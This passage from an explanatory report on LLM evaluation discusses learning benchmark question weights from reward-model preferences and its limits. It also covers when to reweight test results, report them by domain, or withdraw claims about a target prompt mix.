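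Selecting questions without reference to the preference didn't help much. Two existing methods for shortening benchmarks scored 56.4% and 54.0% on the first task, about the same as using every question, because they choose questions that predict the full benchmark score. They did reduce the number of questions needed for alignment. When predicting the order of models with at least 13 billion parameters, learned weights were as accurate on about 1,500 selected questions as on the full set.

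The study contains no new human judgments. The learned weights are fitted to a reward model's preferences among responses to one set of prompts, so they inherit that model's biases. The two judges of helpfulness gave quite different results for the same models and questions, which is a reason to be careful about treating either as the truth. IFEval is also a narrow source of prompts, so a benchmark aligned with ArmoRM's preferences on IFEval may not predict ArmoRM's preferences on requests for advice.

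The method also needs a lot of data. Without knowing in advance which models were informative, the researchers needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of about 20 models worked nearly as well, but the researchers found them by trying many groups and had no reliable way to choose one beforehand. A team with enough preferences to learn the weights can usually ask the same judge about A and B directly. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a new benchmark isn't clear if reliable rankings already exist, and they present the method mainly as a way to study existing benchmarks.

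The 78% accuracy is less useful for comparing two training methods because the leaderboard models came from many developers, and copies of one starting model are probably harder to rank. If A and B give the same answers to every mathematics question but differ in how politely they decline requests, no weighting of the mathematics questions can separate them. The weights also reflect patterns among existing models, such as a tendency for models with good mathematics scores to write responses the judge likes. A new training method could easily break such a pattern. A team that uses learned weights should leave A and B out of the data and fix the weights before looking at either model's results. Otherwise, it could end up choosing the questions on which its favourite does best.

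### Correcting, reporting by domain or withdrawing

Reweighting is reasonable when the team knows the target mix, every important domain appears in the test, and the prompts in each domain resemble those in the target. The effective sample size should also be large enough to detect the gap. The team should report the weights and both the original and corrected results. It should also say so if a modest change in the target mix would reverse the corrected result.

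Reporting results by domain is better than reporting a single reweighted score when the target mix is unknown or readers have different mixes in mind. In the example with 400 advice and 100 code prompts, A leads by 10 points on advice, with a standard error of 2.5, and trails by 4 points on code, with a standard error of 5. A is therefore better on advice, but the code result is too uncertain to show which method is better. Readers couldn't learn either of these things from the reweighted deficit of 1.2 points alone.

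*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) offers some support for splitting results this way. Ranking models separately for specific language and task combinations produced many more win probabilities close to 0 or 1 than ranking them on random subsets of the data. An overall ranking can therefore make two models look close when one is clearly better for a particular use. However, the paper compared finished models, not training methods.

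Some comparisons cannot be corrected. If one paper tested A and another tested B on different prompts, and neither reported results by domain, the results can't be reweighted. Correction is also impossible if some test prompts leaked into only one method's training data and nobody can identify which, or if a large part of the target is missing from the test. The team should then withdraw its claim about the target, but it can often keep a narrower one. A test with 400 advice prompts and no code can't show which method is better for a company whose users mostly ask for code, but it can show that A is 10 points better on advice.
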